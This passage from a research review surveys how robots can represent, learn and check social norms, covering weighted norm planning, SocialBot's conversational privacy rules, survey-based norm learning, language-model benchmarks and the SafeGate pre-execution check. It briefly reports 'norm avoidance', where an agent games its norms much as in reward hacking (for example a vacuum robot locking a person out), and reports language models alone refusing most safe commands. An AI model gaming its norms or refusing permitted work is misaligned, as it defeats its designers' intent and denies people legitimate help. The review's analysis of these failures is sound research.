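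Kasenberg and Scheutz call discounting future penalties debatable and say they adopted it to keep the totals finite. They consider two alternatives. The robot could add up penalties over a fixed number of steps, but it would then ignore everything after the last step. Or it could minimise the average penalty per step over an endless future, but the effect of a temporary violation on that average shrinks to zero, so the robot would have no reason to avoid injuring somebody once. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest that a hybrid might work better but do not develop one.

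For many household jobs, a fixed number of steps seems the least bad option. A robot that cleans for an hour and then hands over to a person could count every violation in that hour equally. It would still need to account for what it leaves behind, such as glass on the floor at the end of the shift.

### What the robot has to know and compute

The calculation requires the probability of every outcome of every action, and Kasenberg and Scheutz assume that the robot knows them all. A real vacuum cleaner would not know, for example, that its owner changes rooms with probability 0.125. They also assume that the robot can tell which state it is in. They point to existing research on planning with unknown probabilities and incomplete observation that could be used to relax both assumptions.

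The harder limit is computation, since the time and memory required grow exponentially with the number of norms. For every ordinary action, the robot has to consider each combination of kept and suspended norms. Four norms have 16 combinations, and twenty have more than a million. Each added automaton also multiplies the number of combined states. Kasenberg and Scheutz accept that the method quickly becomes impractical even for moderately sized sets of norms. They propose using heuristics to select the norms likely to matter and leave out the rest. A care robot would have far more than four norms, so it would depend heavily on this filter, and any norm the filter missed would not affect what the robot did.

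Later work approaches some of these problems through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy by trying actions and receiving rewards, without needing the probabilities in advance. Benoît Alcaraz's 2026 thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, describes several ways to add norms. In AJAR, an earlier framework by Alcaraz and colleagues, a judging component scores the agent's conduct and combines that score with the reward for the task. This brings back the problem of trading morality against success at the task. In Emery Neufeld's Norm-Guided Reinforcement Learning, the agent also learns to do its task well but puts complying with norms first.

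Alcaraz's own design, π-NoCCHIO, has a learning agent and a set of advisors that represent different stakeholders. The advisors argue for and against applying a norm in the current situation, and a symbolic reasoning engine decides which arguments prevail. The norms in its examples include bans on speeding and on stopping on the road. Deciding first whether a norm applies could remove some conflicts before the robot has to weigh them. For example, if the engine accepts an argument that the ban on stopping does not apply when a pedestrian is in the way, the robot can stop without violating that norm.

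People still have to write the norms and the arguments. Alcaraz identifies this as a limit on the approach's ability to scale, because finding all the reasons for an exception may be harder than writing the norm, and therefore adds an algorithm that extracts such reasons from data. The algorithm reduces this manual work but does not supply the weights that Kasenberg and Scheutz's system needs. Learning by trial and error also has a drawback for a robot among people, because the program has to commit some violations, or at least simulate them, before it can learn to avoid them.

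Alcaraz also identifies a problem he calls norm avoidance, in which an agent games its norms instead of behaving as its designer intended. He compares it to reward hacking, where a program scores highly without doing the job, and proposes ways to reduce it in learning agents. An agent that plans for the lowest cost could do the same. If the vacuum robot could lock doors, the lowest-cost way to satisfy its cleaning norm might be to shut the person out of both rooms, which none of its four norms would forbid.

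## Norms that people state and revise in conversation

Someone must write the norms for Kasenberg and Scheutz's vacuum robot and choose their weights before it starts work. Another approach lets the people affected by a norm state it in ordinary words and correct it when they change their minds. For example, a patient knows better than an engineer does who should see her medical records, and her answer may change if she marries or divorces. Olson (2025), in *A Formal Theory of Norms*, a doctoral dissertation at Northwestern University, adds that encoding norms by hand requires expensive experts and builds in their biases.

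Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, describe SocialBot, which chats with members of a university computer science department over Microsoft Teams. SocialBot has no body, but it runs on Companion, a cognitive architecture like DIARC. In their running example, a woman called Karli first says, "Do not share my medical records." After she marries, she adds, "You may tell my husband what prescriptions I'm taking." When she has children, she says, "You must share my health conditions with my children."

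### From a sentence to a norm

SocialBot stores each of these statements as a norm frame, a record with separate slots for context, behaviour and status. For Karli's statement about her husband, the slots hold roughly this:

- **Context:** somebody is Karli's husband.
- **Behaviour:** SocialBot reveals one of Karli's prescriptions to that person.
- **Status:** optional.

The frame also has a time stamp, and it goes into a part of the knowledge base reserved for Karli.

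A parser turns the sentence into logical statements, and rules written by the researchers search these statements for the parts of the norm that fill the slots. "Must", "should" and plain commands make a behaviour obligatory, "may" and "can" make it optional, and "do not" makes it impermissible. Olson tested an earlier set of about fifty rules on 50 sentences that state norms, from sources such as etiquette books, and 55 that do not, such as "Karli yelled in the library". The software recognised 48 of the 50 norms and gave all 48 the right meaning, but wrongly classified two of the other sentences as norms. Olson calls the 50 sentences a training set, so the score may not predict how the rules would handle new ones. The rules also did not record who a norm was about, so "Karli should not eat in the library" would become a ban on everyone.

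Engineers still decide which norms people can teach a robot. Olson and Salas-Damian, for example, had to write another 57 rules before SocialBot could interpret norms about sharing people's preferences.

Revising a stored frame can also go wrong. In one of Olson's examples, Karli bans cooking peppers with a plastic spatula and later says she doesn't mind if her son is asleep. Olson adds "her son is asleep" to the context slot of the ban. But that slot determines when a norm applies, so the frame now bans the spatula only while the boy is asleep, the reverse of what Karli meant. Storing her second remark as a separate permission, as SocialBot does with revisions, avoids the problem.

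### Permission as a precondition

Companion's planner has a library of methods for breaking a task into smaller steps, each with preconditions. Olson and colleagues add a precondition that the person concerned would consider the action permissible. If Jan asks what Karli likes, SocialBot goes through these steps:

1. It collects the facts of the conversation, which provide the context.
2. It works out that Jan is asking about Karli's likes.
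3. It looks up what Karli likes. If it finds nothing, it replies, "I don't know."
4. It tries to prove from Karli's statements that it may tell Jan. If it cannot, it replies, "Sorry I can't say."
5. Otherwise it answers the question.

DIARC's 2022 rule about Ravenna's mug also used permission as a precondition. However, Ravenna could never take her permission back, while Karli can do so by saying one sentence.

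Because SocialBot looks up the answer before checking permission, replying "I can't say" reveals that it has something to hide. This hardly matters if the secret is that Karli likes juice. But if someone asked a medical version of SocialBot whether she takes antidepressants, the difference between "I don't know" and "I can't say" could give the answer away. Using the same reply in both cases would prevent this.

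The precondition can block an action but never prompt one. Olson and colleagues describe norms in this system as guard rails, not motivators, and they reduce every obligation to a permission. Karli's statement that SocialBot "must" inform her children allows it to answer a child who asks, but the obligation alone will never make it contact them. A care robot built this way could have a duty to call for help and still do nothing unless another part of its software gave it that goal.

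The system also needs a default for acts that no statement covers. Olson and colleagues define two:

- **Prohibitive closure:** if the program cannot prove that an act is permissible, it treats the act as impermissible.
- **Permissive closure:** if the program cannot prove that an act is impermissible, it treats the act as permissible.

Prohibitive and permissive closure both use negation as failure. Under prohibitive closure, an act is forbidden if the robot cannot derive that it is permitted; under permissive closure, an act is permitted if the robot cannot derive that it is forbidden. Olson and colleagues think prohibitive closure is more reasonable for sensitive acts such as sharing personal information, and permissive closure for simple ones such as walking or sitting. SocialBot uses prohibitive closure.

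### Which statement wins

To settle a conflict between two statements, the program must determine whether the behaviour in one covers the behaviour in the other. It tests this with a hypothetical act. For example, it temporarily assumes that it has told an invented person that Karli has dementia, then checks whether it can infer that it has shared a medical record. The knowledge base must list dementia information as a kind of medical record, or a ban on sharing medical records will not cover the diagnosis.

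Under prohibitive closure, an act is permissible if Karli has stated a permission that covers it and no prohibition defeats that permission. A prohibition that applies in the current context defeats a permission in either of two cases:

- Karli stated the prohibition later, and it covers everything the permission covers.
- The prohibition covers the act in question but not everything the permission covers. Here it does not matter which came first.

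It follows that a permission prevails over a prohibition only if Karli stated it later and it falls entirely within the prohibition. The rules give these results for her records:

| Earlier statement | Later statement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not share my records | You may tell my husband my prescriptions | The husband may hear about prescriptions, and the rest of the ban stands |
| You must share my health conditions with my children | Do not share my records | The ban cancels the permission to tell the children |
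| You may share my records | Do not tell my husband my prescriptions | The ban stands as an exception |
| Do not tell my husband my prescriptions | You may share my records | The ban still stands as an exception |

These results favour privacy, because a broad ban cancels an earlier narrow permission, but a broad permission does not lift an earlier narrow ban. If Karli wants her husband to know about her prescriptions after all, she has to mention that case specifically. She might wrongly assume that "you may share my records" was enough.

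Two norms can also overlap only in part. Suppose Karli has said that SocialBot may share her medical records and also that it must not upset her husband. These norms conflict only when sharing a record would upset him. In those cases, the prohibition overrides the permission, whichever she stated first. This is more cautious than going by recency alone, which would let a later permission override the prohibition. It also requires the program to predict what will upset her husband, which is much harder than comparing dates.

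Specificity plays a different role here than in the group's earlier view. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024), in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, argued that *lex specialis*, the maxim that the more specific norm prevails, is "a red herring" and that only recency settles real conflicts. Their argument relies on standard deontic logic, in which a duty carries over to more general acts and a ban carries over to more specific ones. For example, a duty to wear a helmet implies a duty to wear head protection, and a ban on cooking implies a ban on cooking vegetables. If somebody must cook on Monday but must not cook vegetables, the specific ban prevails only because the duty to cook does not conflict with it, since the person can cook something else.

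That argument does not apply to SocialBot's permissions. In the 2024 calculus, "cooking is optional" implies that no particular kind of cooking is obligatory, but not that every kind is allowed. SocialBot has to decide whether to answer a question, so its rules support a stronger conclusion. From "you may share my preferences", it infers that it may share any preference with anybody. This permission does conflict with a narrower ban, which the program resolves by favoring the more specific rule.

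Olson admits that the stronger inference will have undesirable results when a speaker has not yet stated all her exceptions, but he considers it reasonably safe because people can clarify what they meant. That seems right for food preferences, but once SocialBot had revealed a diagnosis, Karli could not undo the disclosure by clarifying.

The rules also have a problem that Olson and colleagues do not discuss. Only the behaviour slots are used to decide which of two norms is more specific. Suppose Karli says, "Do not share my records with my husband," and later, "You may share my records." Her ban is narrower than the permission, so it stays in force. But if the ban was "Do not share my records while my husband is in the room", his presence belongs in the context slot. The two behaviours are then identical, so the later permission overrides the ban even while he is listening. Most people would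 probably treat both bans as exceptions to the permission.

The other problem affects permissive closure. In the rule printed in the dissertation, a permission defeats an earlier ban if it falls within the ban and applies in the current context. The rule doesn't check whether the permission covers the act being considered. If Karli bans sharing her records and then makes an exception for her husband, the exception defeats the whole ban. When a neighbour asks about her prescriptions, the program can no longer prove that telling him is impermissible, so it tells him. Adding a condition that the permission must cover the act would fix this. SocialBot's experiment could not have revealed the fault, because SocialBot uses the other default.

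### The 1,536 test dialogues

Olson and colleagues tested SocialBot on 1,536 synthetic dialogues covering the different types of conflict. In each one, a user states two preferences and two norms, and a second user then asks about the first user's preferences. In one dialogue, Plato says he likes juice and soda, then adds, "Do not share my preferences about drinks with Socrates," and "You may share my preferences about juice." When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the expected answer is "I can't say", because the two norms only partly overlap and the prohibition takes precedence.

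SocialBot gave the expected answer every time, which is good evidence that the researchers implemented the logic correctly and that the language rules could handle the test sentences. Because the researchers wrote the expected answers themselves, the results don't show that other people would agree with them. Somebody listening to Plato might well take his last sentence as an exception for juice.

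The test also covered only one action, sharing a preference, and the preferences concerned only food, drink and academic subjects. Each dialogue had two norms, one fewer than Karli's story. Olson and colleagues point out that choosing at random among the five possible replies would almost never produce a perfect score, but beating chance is a low standard for a program that follows explicit rules. They were collecting real conversations, which would be a harder test because people phrase things unpredictably and leave out exceptions they consider obvious.

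### Karli's records under numerical weights

Kasenberg and Scheutz's system would instead weigh Karli's statements against each other. Suppose an engineer gives the ban on sharing her records a weight of 50 and the duty to answer her children's questions about her health a weight of 30. One of the children asks what is wrong with her. Answering would violate the ban and refusing would violate the duty, so the robot refuses because the ban has the greater weight. If the duty had a weight of 60, the robot would answer.

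With fixed weights, the order of Karli's statements makes no difference. SocialBot, by contrast, would answer the child if the duty came last and refuse if the ban came last.

The weighted system also cannot represent Karli's permission to tell her husband about her prescriptions, because it treats every norm as an obligation. A permission alone has no more effect than it does in Jackson and colleagues' planner. Telling the husband would still carry a penalty of 50 and refusing would carry none, so the robot would refuse him despite Karli's consent. To prevent this, an engineer would have to rewrite the ban to exclude him, and rewrite it again whenever Karli changed her mind. SocialBot instead keeps her old statements and determines which ones still hold.

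The two systems interpret conflict differently. SocialBot treats Karli's later statement as a change in what she wants, so telling the children wrongs nobody. The weighted robot treats both norms as still in force, so it counts telling the children as a violation even when it decides to tell them. It would also have a reason to avoid the children so that they couldn't ask.

Weights work better when the conflict does not come from a change of mind. Suppose Karli is unconscious and a paramedic asks what medication she takes. If she never gave permission to share this, SocialBot's rules require it to refuse. The weighted robot could also consider its norm against letting people come to harm, which has a weight of 40,000 in the vacuum-cleaner example. If the ban on sharing has a weight of 50, the robot would break it when keeping quiet raised the chance of injury by more than 1 in 800, since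 40,000 / 800 = 50. A robot could use both methods, first working out what Karli currently wants and then weighing her wishes against its other duties.

### Who may teach the robot

SocialBot follows the norms of whoever owns the information, so Jan cannot give it permission to reveal what Karli likes. The researchers built this principle into the plan, and users cannot change it. It works well when the information concerns one person, but information about a hereditary disease also concerns Karli's relatives. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot weigh the norms of several people.

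SocialBot also assumes that people mean what they say. In the 2024 paper, Olson and colleagues note that speakers can lie and leave the problem of unreliable speakers for later. DIARC's 2022 rules required the robot to trust a speaker before believing a factual claim. Karli is the best authority on her own wishes, so for norms about her records the main questions are whether the speaker is Karli and whether she is sincere. Teams accounts help identify users, but a robot in a busy kitchen would have to recognise Karli's voice or face.

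Ownership does not determine who may teach a robot more general norms, such as whether it may hit people. Olson argues that learning such norms purely from other people is unsafe even when the lessons happen to be right. Malicious, joking or tired teachers might have taught the opposite, and the program would have accepted it just as readily. No sensor can detect that an act is wrong, whereas people can use instruments to check a claim about what the moon is made of. Olson concludes that a program needs some moral principles that nobody can teach it to abandon. His argument assumes that objective moral truths exist, but an engineer who doubts this might still want a robot to have a few norms that users cannot change.

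In *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, Olson and Forbus (2023) tested this idea with five fixed moral axioms. Four prohibit harming others, treating them unfairly, restricting their freedom and blocking their access to resources. The fifth is a duty to help. The program uses background knowledge to apply these axioms to particular acts. For example, from the facts that a dog is an agent and that kicking an agent harms it, the program infers that kicking a dog is impermissible. Such conclusions override anything people teach it. If the axioms don't determine whether an act is permissible, the program accepts what it has learned from others.

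For the test, Olson and Forbus took 109 acts from studies of how people distinguish moral rules from conventions. They then taught the program reversed norms, so that hitting people and eating with one's fingers both became obligatory. The program should have rejected the reversed moral norms and accepted the reversed conventions:

| Type of norm | Desired response | With axioms | Without axioms |
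|---|---|---|---|
| Moral prohibitions | Reject the reversed norm | 27 of 27 | 0 of 27 |
| Moral obligations | Reject the reversed norm | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Conventions | Accept the reversed norm | 74 of 75 | 75 of 75 |

The axioms therefore blocked bad lessons about prohibitions and interfered little with harmless customs. The program wrongly rejected only one convention, about talking back to a teacher, which its background knowledge linked to harm.

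The result for obligations is poor because a general duty to help does not make any particular kind of help a duty, whereas a ban on harm covers every kind of harm. Olson and Forbus acknowledge that their program could not reject the instruction "you should not help someone that is injured". They suggest replacing the general duty with more specific ones, or having the program consider what would happen if it did nothing. SocialBot turns obligations into permissions, so both systems protect much better against harmful actions than against harmful inaction.

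Even the prohibition on harm can lead to contradictions. A surgeon who has a duty to cure a patient may have to cut the patient open, so the rules can imply that harm is both obligatory and forbidden. Olson and Forbus see such contradictions as useful because they reveal moral dilemmas, and suggest resolving these dilemmas by comparing degrees of harm. The program would then need a way to rank or weigh harms in addition to its axioms.

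The axioms also depend on how much the program knows. Olson's dissertation describes a version of the test with two more axioms, one against lying and one against breaking agreements. For that version, he added 120 facts and 20 rules to the existing knowledge base, including a rule that banishing people because of a disability is discrimination. Without such knowledge, the axioms can fail to block a harmful instruction. A kitchen robot that does not know that peanuts can kill somebody with an allergy would have no reason to reject a norm requiring them in every soup.

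## Learning norms from human judgements and language models

SocialBot learns only what somebody tells it. A robot in a public library cannot wait for every visitor to explain the rules, and people follow many of those rules without stating them. Sarathy (2019), in *Learning Context-Sensitive Norms under Uncertainty*, argues that having an engineer write the rules down in advance isn't enough, because norms can change as members join and leave a society.

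Norms also differ widely between places. Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017), in *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*, showed 100 people pictures of everyday scenes and asked them to list what one may, should or must not do there. Among the seven permitted actions mentioned most often for each of eight scenes, 56 in all, only five came up for more than one scene. In a second experiment, people looking at the library picture judged the library's own seven actions to be allowed 99% of the time, but actions from the other scenes' lists, such as running and eating, only 43% of the time.

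### Counting people's answers

Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, used answers like these to teach two simulated agents what people may do in a library and in a boardroom. The agents learn norms much like the ones in Jackson and colleagues' planner, with a context, a status and an action. Each norm also carries a pair of numbers between 0 and 1, as in this ban on yelling:

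[0.9, 1] :: in(library, X) ⟹ F action(X, yelling)

The lower number, α, measures the evidence for the norm. The upper number, β, is 1 minus the evidence against it, so the gap between them shows how much evidence is missing. The scheme comes from Dempster-Shafer theory, a branch of mathematics for reasoning with incomplete evidence. A single probability of 0.5 could mean people are evenly split or nobody has been asked. With an interval, an even split among many people gives a result close to [0.5, 0.5], and no data gives [0, 1].

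Every norm starts at [0, 1], and the algorithm adjusts both numbers after each answer. When the answer is a plain yes (1) or no (0), the calculation comes down to this:

- new α = p₁ × old α + p₂ × answer
- new β = p₁ × old β + p₂ × answer

The weights p₁ and p₂ add up to 1 and determine how much the agent relies on what it already knows. If p₁ is 0.9, one yes turns [0, 1] into [0.1, 1], and a no then turns that into [0.09, 0.9]. Old answers lose influence as new ones arrive, so the agent can follow a norm that changes. A short run of bad answers can also mislead it, because with these weights seven answers in a row count for more than everything before them.

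The first agent always knew which room it was in. It ended up with these intervals for whether an action is permitted:

| Action | People who said yes, library | Learned interval | People who said yes, boardroom | Learned interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 100% | [0.63, 1.00] | 93% | [0.59, 0.95] |
| Talking | 42% | [0.27, 0.64] | 100% | [0.62, 1.00] |
| Walking | 91% | [0.57, 0.94] | 32% | [0.21, 0.57] |
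| Drinking | No data | [0, 1] | 72% | [0.44, 0.81] |

All the intervals based on data are about 0.37 wide, whether people agreed or not. The width reflects the number of answers, and disagreement affects only the interval's position.

The second agent could not tell which room it was in while it crossed from the library to the boardroom, so it counted what it saw during the crossing as evidence about both rooms. Its interval for talking in the library was [0.57, 0.78], which is narrower than the first agent's but excludes the true value of 0.42. The extra data made this agent more confident but less accurate, and the error cannot be detected from the interval alone.

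### From an interval to a decision

Neither of the 2017 papers connects the learner to a robot's pre-execution check, but doing so would not be hard. The robot could go ahead if the whole interval lies above 0.5, refuse if it all lies below 0.5, and otherwise ask somebody. With the first agent's intervals, the robot would read in either room and talk in the boardroom, but it would ask before talking in the library or walking around the boardroom. With this much data, it would go ahead without asking only if about four in five people had said yes, and refuse only if about four in five had said no.

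The second agent would talk in the library without asking, although most people had said this was not allowed. A robot that learns this way therefore needs to recognise places reliably while it learns and when it acts.

An interval also doesn't measure how serious a violation would be. Even if everyone agrees that people should push in their chairs, a robot should leave the chair out if somebody is choking. So intervals cannot replace the weights in Kasenberg and Scheutz's system.

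Another difficulty is that the experiment's "observations" were survey answers to a direct question about what is allowed, whereas a robot in a real library would see only what people do. Sarathy and colleagues propose treating an action as a sign that the person endorses it, so every loud phone call would count as evidence that loud phone calls are acceptable. They allow for this by weighting sources differently, so that a librarian or a sign could count for more than a visitor, but someone has to set those weights.

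### Collecting a first set of norms and correcting it

In *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020) think that writing out every norm is too cumbersome and that learning from observation alone is misleading. They propose starting with a survey of the community where the robot will work, supplemented by sources such as training manuals and interviews. This produces an initial norm base, which people then correct.

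Each of their norms has two numbers that the 2017 norms lack. One is force, which measures how strongly people demand that others comply, from −1 for the strongest prohibition to +1 for the strongest prescription. The other is prevalence, the extent to which people actually comply. Force can be high when prevalence is not, as with a speed limit that everybody defends but half the drivers ignore. People largely agree on how to order phrases such as "frowned upon", "unacceptable" and "forbidden" by strength, so a survey could measure force using ordinary words.

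A norm's force could supply some of the missing weights. Malle and colleagues suggest treating efficiency as one more norm, with a force of perhaps 0.3, so that the robot can compare saving time with being polite. But if the robot simply added up the forces of the norms it broke, four lapses in efficiency would outweigh one violation of the strongest prohibition. To prevent this, a designer would have to make the penalty for breaking a norm rise much more steeply than the norm's force.

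The surveys also suggest that prohibitions, which a check needs most, are the hardest norms to collect. People listed an average of 1.5 fewer prohibitions than prescriptions per scene, and they recognised prohibitions less reliably and more slowly. Observation doesn't supply the missing prohibitions, because people in a well-behaved community rarely break one and get told off for it.

For this reason, Malle and colleagues want robots to practise in a "norm-learning game" before they go to work. Someone gives the robot a context and a task, such as taking medication to a patient's room, and the robot proposes a series of actions. The person can then correct it in three ways:

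- by telling it that it has mistaken the context
- by adding a norm, for example that it needs the chief physician's permission before it picks up pain medication
- by changing the force of a norm it already has, for example if it enters a room without announcing itself first

The game takes place in text or virtual reality, so the robot can propose something terrible without hurting anyone. However, the teachers can identify a prohibition only if the robot happens to propose violating it and they notice the problem. Malle and colleagues had not yet fully tested the method when they published it.

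*Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* (2022) let a simulated robot learn from both instruction and feedback as it crossed a grid of rooms. The robot learned to reach its goal with few violations, and it learned faster when teachers told it which rooms were acceptable instead of correcting its individual moves. It learned a reward function, which scores behaviour. A planner can use the score, but the robot cannot quote it as the rule that a command would break, whereas DIARC could quote a rule in the case of Ravenna's mug.

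### Asking a language model which mug

Surveys are slow, and each covers only a few places. A large language model, trained on enormous amounts of text, may already have learned many everyday norms. Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where Norms and References Collide*, using a set of scenes called SNIC (Situated Norms in Context). Most of these researchers, including Scheutz, work at Tufts.

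SNIC concerns the step before the norm check, where the robot works out which object a speaker means. For example, someone in a kitchen might say "pass me a mug" when one mug is clean and two have old coffee in them. The speaker probably means the clean one if people are about to have a drink, but a dirty one is more likely if they are washing up. A robot running DIARC would have to identify the right mug before checking whether it may hand it over, because otherwise it would check the wrong action.

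The researchers wrote 120 short scenes, each with an ambiguous command and five to seven objects. They recruited 210 people online, gave each person six scenes, and asked which object or objects the speaker meant. They kept the 51 scenes in which the object they expected got or tied for the most votes. A program then varied the objects and settings to produce 9,000 new cases, which nobody checked with people. There were 1,000 cases for each of seven norms and each of two conflicts between norms.

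Even in the 51 scenes that remained, people often disagreed with the expected answer. Depending on the norm, only 31% to 65% of answers named the expected object and nothing else. Agreement was lowest for a conflict in a library, where the norm was to pick up dirty things from the floor before books. Across all 460 answers, half named the expected object alone, 34% named it together with others, and 16% left it out. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among respondents (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), ranged from −0.11 to 0.22.

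Abrams and colleagues ran twelve language models on the 9,000 cases in three ways: with the scene in words, with a formal description added, and with a list of the relevant social norms added as well. These are the percentages of expected answers for four of the models and the average for all twelve:

| Model | Words only | Plus formal description | Plus list of norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 3B | 33.7 | 12.0 | 26.6 |
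| Qwen-2.5 14B | 44.8 | 45.1 | 80.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.6 | 51.4 | 93.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.0 | 59.6 | 99.6 |
| Average of all twelve | 45.0 | 43.6 | 70.5 |

Abrams and colleagues conclude that the models lack a strong grasp of unstated norms. This is hard to accept as it stands, because a model that scores 57% does not look clearly worse than people who chose only the expected object half the time. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, since people could choose several objects and saw only the original scenes. When people disagree this much, the best response may be to ask a clarifying question such as "the clean one?" SNIC deliberately leaves out such questions to test what a model can infer from the scene alone.

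The last column is more useful to somebody building a robot. GPT-4.1 gave the expected answer almost every time when it was given the norms, which suggests that an explicit norm base remains valuable even if a language model interprets it. But the list had only a handful of norms, the same ones the researchers had used to decide the right answers, whereas a care robot would have to find the relevant norm among hundreds.

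SNIC tests how models interpret commands. Every scene contains an object that the robot could properly hand over or clean, so a high score does not show that a model would refuse a command when it should. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and far more capable ones have appeared since.

### Logic, comic strips and unspoken rules

To apply norms, a language model has to draw the right conclusions from words such as "must" and "may". In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) gave five models short inferences and asked whether each conclusion followed. On 640 problems about obligation and permission, GPT-4o answered 84% correctly without examples and 97% when the prompt included one worked example of each inference pattern.

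Most of the models had trouble inferring "you may do this" from "you must do this". A robot that acts only on proof of permission needs this inference, because without it the robot could refuse to do something it is obliged to do. Some of the errors may come from the wording, though. In one problem, the premise was that you must look after your health, and the conclusion was that you "can choose to" do so. GPT-4o answered that this does not follow because a duty leaves no choice, which is a sensible reply in ordinary English.

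The content of a problem also affected the answers, although it should make no difference to the logic. GPT-4o scored 94% on problems that fitted common sense and 72% on those that contradicted it. A robot has to reason just as well about the many workplace rules that look odd to outsiders, such as a ban on opening one particular window.

Robots also have to recognise norms in what they see. Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026), in *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, tested five models on 30 short stories about familiar norms, such as knocking before entering a room and not littering. Each story came both as text and as a four-panel comic strip. The models answered eight questions about each version, including what the norm was and whether anybody had broken it. On average, they got 95% right from the text and 84% from the pictures. GPT-4o did best, with 98.75% from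 the text and 92.5% from the pictures.

The models did worst on stories in which somebody punishes bystanders for failing to punish a rule-breaker, but a household robot will rarely need to understand such cases. Their weaker performance on pictures than on text is a bigger concern, because a robot starts from camera images. The test was also easier than a pre-execution check in one respect, because each violation had already happened in the story, while a robot has to recognise that its own next action would violate a norm.

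These tests all use norms that probably appeared in the models' training data. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can pick up norms they have never seen. A newcomer model joined a group of models that discussed difficult exam questions. The group followed an arbitrary rule that nobody explained to the newcomer, such as replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble", and refused to share its reasoning with anyone who broke the rule.

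The newcomer largely failed to follow the rules when given only a memory of earlier discussions, even if it ran on a version of Claude Sonnet, one of Anthropic's stronger models. It did much better with an added component that analysed the others' messages and edited the newcomer's to match. But when individual members had harmless habits, the newcomer copied those too. In one case, the actual rule was to include a certain symbol, but the newcomer concluded that every message also needed a second symbol and two particular words.

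Wynn and colleagues then gave copying a downside by limiting the newcomer to 200 words and giving the other members long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. Children in similar experiments copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside, but the models kept copying, and their success at both the real rule and the exam questions fell sharply.

This was a text discussion among programs, but a hospital robot could make the same mistake. If every nurse disinfects her hands before entering a room and one also taps the door frame, the robot should learn the disinfecting as a norm and ignore the tapping. Counting sources, as the 2017 algorithm does, would help on a large ward, where one nurse's habit would get little support. It would help much less in a small group like the newcomer's, which had only two other members.

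### Letting a language model propose and a program decide

*From Language to Action* (2026) describes a robot system in which a language model receives the instruction, makes the plan and recovers from failures. The only limit on the model is a fixed set of tools, such as "look around" and "move to". These tools restrict it to planning actions the robot can perform, but don't check whether the robot should perform them.

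Lindes and Skiker (2025), in *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World*, give the language model a smaller part. Their design centres on an agent built in Soar, a cognitive architecture that, like DIARC, has its own memory and reasoning. The agent uses a language model to translate what people say and to supply common-sense knowledge. Before acting on the model's output, the agent can check it against what it knows about the situation or ask a person to confirm it. For example, a kitchen robot might learn from the model that people store knives in a drawer, then find that this household keeps them on the wall.

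The same arrangement would suit norms. The language model could suggest that a mug with a name on it belongs to somebody, and the agent could ask a person to confirm this before adding it to the norm base. An engineer could also add the model's output to Sarathy and colleagues' algorithm as another source with a low weight. However, Lindes and Skiker had built little of their system. They report three simple experiments with ChatGPT on understanding language, and the checks they describe concern facts about the situation.

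#### SafeGate

Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, built and tested a hybrid called SafeGate. It deals with hazards, which are a narrower subject than norms, though they include invasions of privacy and loss of dignity.

A language model first reads the command, a description of the scene, and whatever the robot knows about itself and the person it serves. It lists possible hazards and any missing information. For "bring the hot coffee to my daughter", the daughter's age might be missing. The software then matches each hazard to a template from a library that people wrote, which states how to prevent that kind of harm. Finally, an ordinary program with no language model in it applies these rules in order and stops at the first one that fits:

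1. If a severe hazard cannot be prevented, reject the command.
2. If it is unclear whether a severe hazard can be prevented, ask.
3. If a hazard matches no template, wait until somebody adds one.
4. If critical information is missing, ask.
5. If the language model is unsure about a critical hazard, ask.
6. Otherwise, authorize the command.

Authorization comes with conditions, which the software takes from the templates. Some must hold throughout the task, some only before a particular action, and some make the robot stop at once. The software steps through the plan to see whether it would break any of them, and checks them again while the robot works.

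Obi and colleagues compared SafeGate with two language models working alone and with two earlier systems, SELP and RoboGuard, that rely on constraints. They used a benchmark of 230 commands:

| System | Safe commands authorized | Unsafe commands authorized | Ambiguous commands on which it asked or waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
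| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% | Cannot ask |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% | Cannot ask |

SafeGate itself runs on GPT-4o, so the first two rows show what the extra structure adds. With it, the model accepted nearly all of the safe commands instead of about half, and still accepted none of the 100 unsafe ones. This is the best evidence here for dividing the work between a language model and fixed rules.

The last column shows that SafeGate handled ambiguous commands worse than GPT-4o alone. For a command such as bringing somebody a bottle with unknown contents, the right answer in the benchmark was to ask. SafeGate asked in little more than a quarter of these cases, while GPT-4o alone asked in nine out of ten. Some of SafeGate's success with safe commands may therefore come from a general tendency to decide without asking. Obi and colleagues say that the handling of ambiguous commands needs more work.

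In a further test, SafeGate blocked all 30 simulated household tasks. All 30 were hazardous, so a robot that refused everything would have done equally well. For the trials on a real robot, the paper reports only general impressions.

The fixed rules always give the same decision for the same list of hazards, but this guarantee is limited because the language model writes the list and judges how severe each hazard is. If the model overlooks a hazard, the last rule authorizes the command. SafeGate also has no rule about who may give orders or who owns what, so it would stop the robot from handing over Ravenna's mug only if the language model listed taking it as a hazard.

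#### Checking the plan a model writes

A program can also check a language model's plan against formal rules. In *EvoPlan* (2026), a language model proposes a plan for a problem written in PDDL, the notation that Jackson and colleagues' planner uses. One program checks whether the steps are valid, and another checks the robot's intended path against rules about movement. If a check fails, the language model tries to repair the plan. The system ran on a real wheeled robot.

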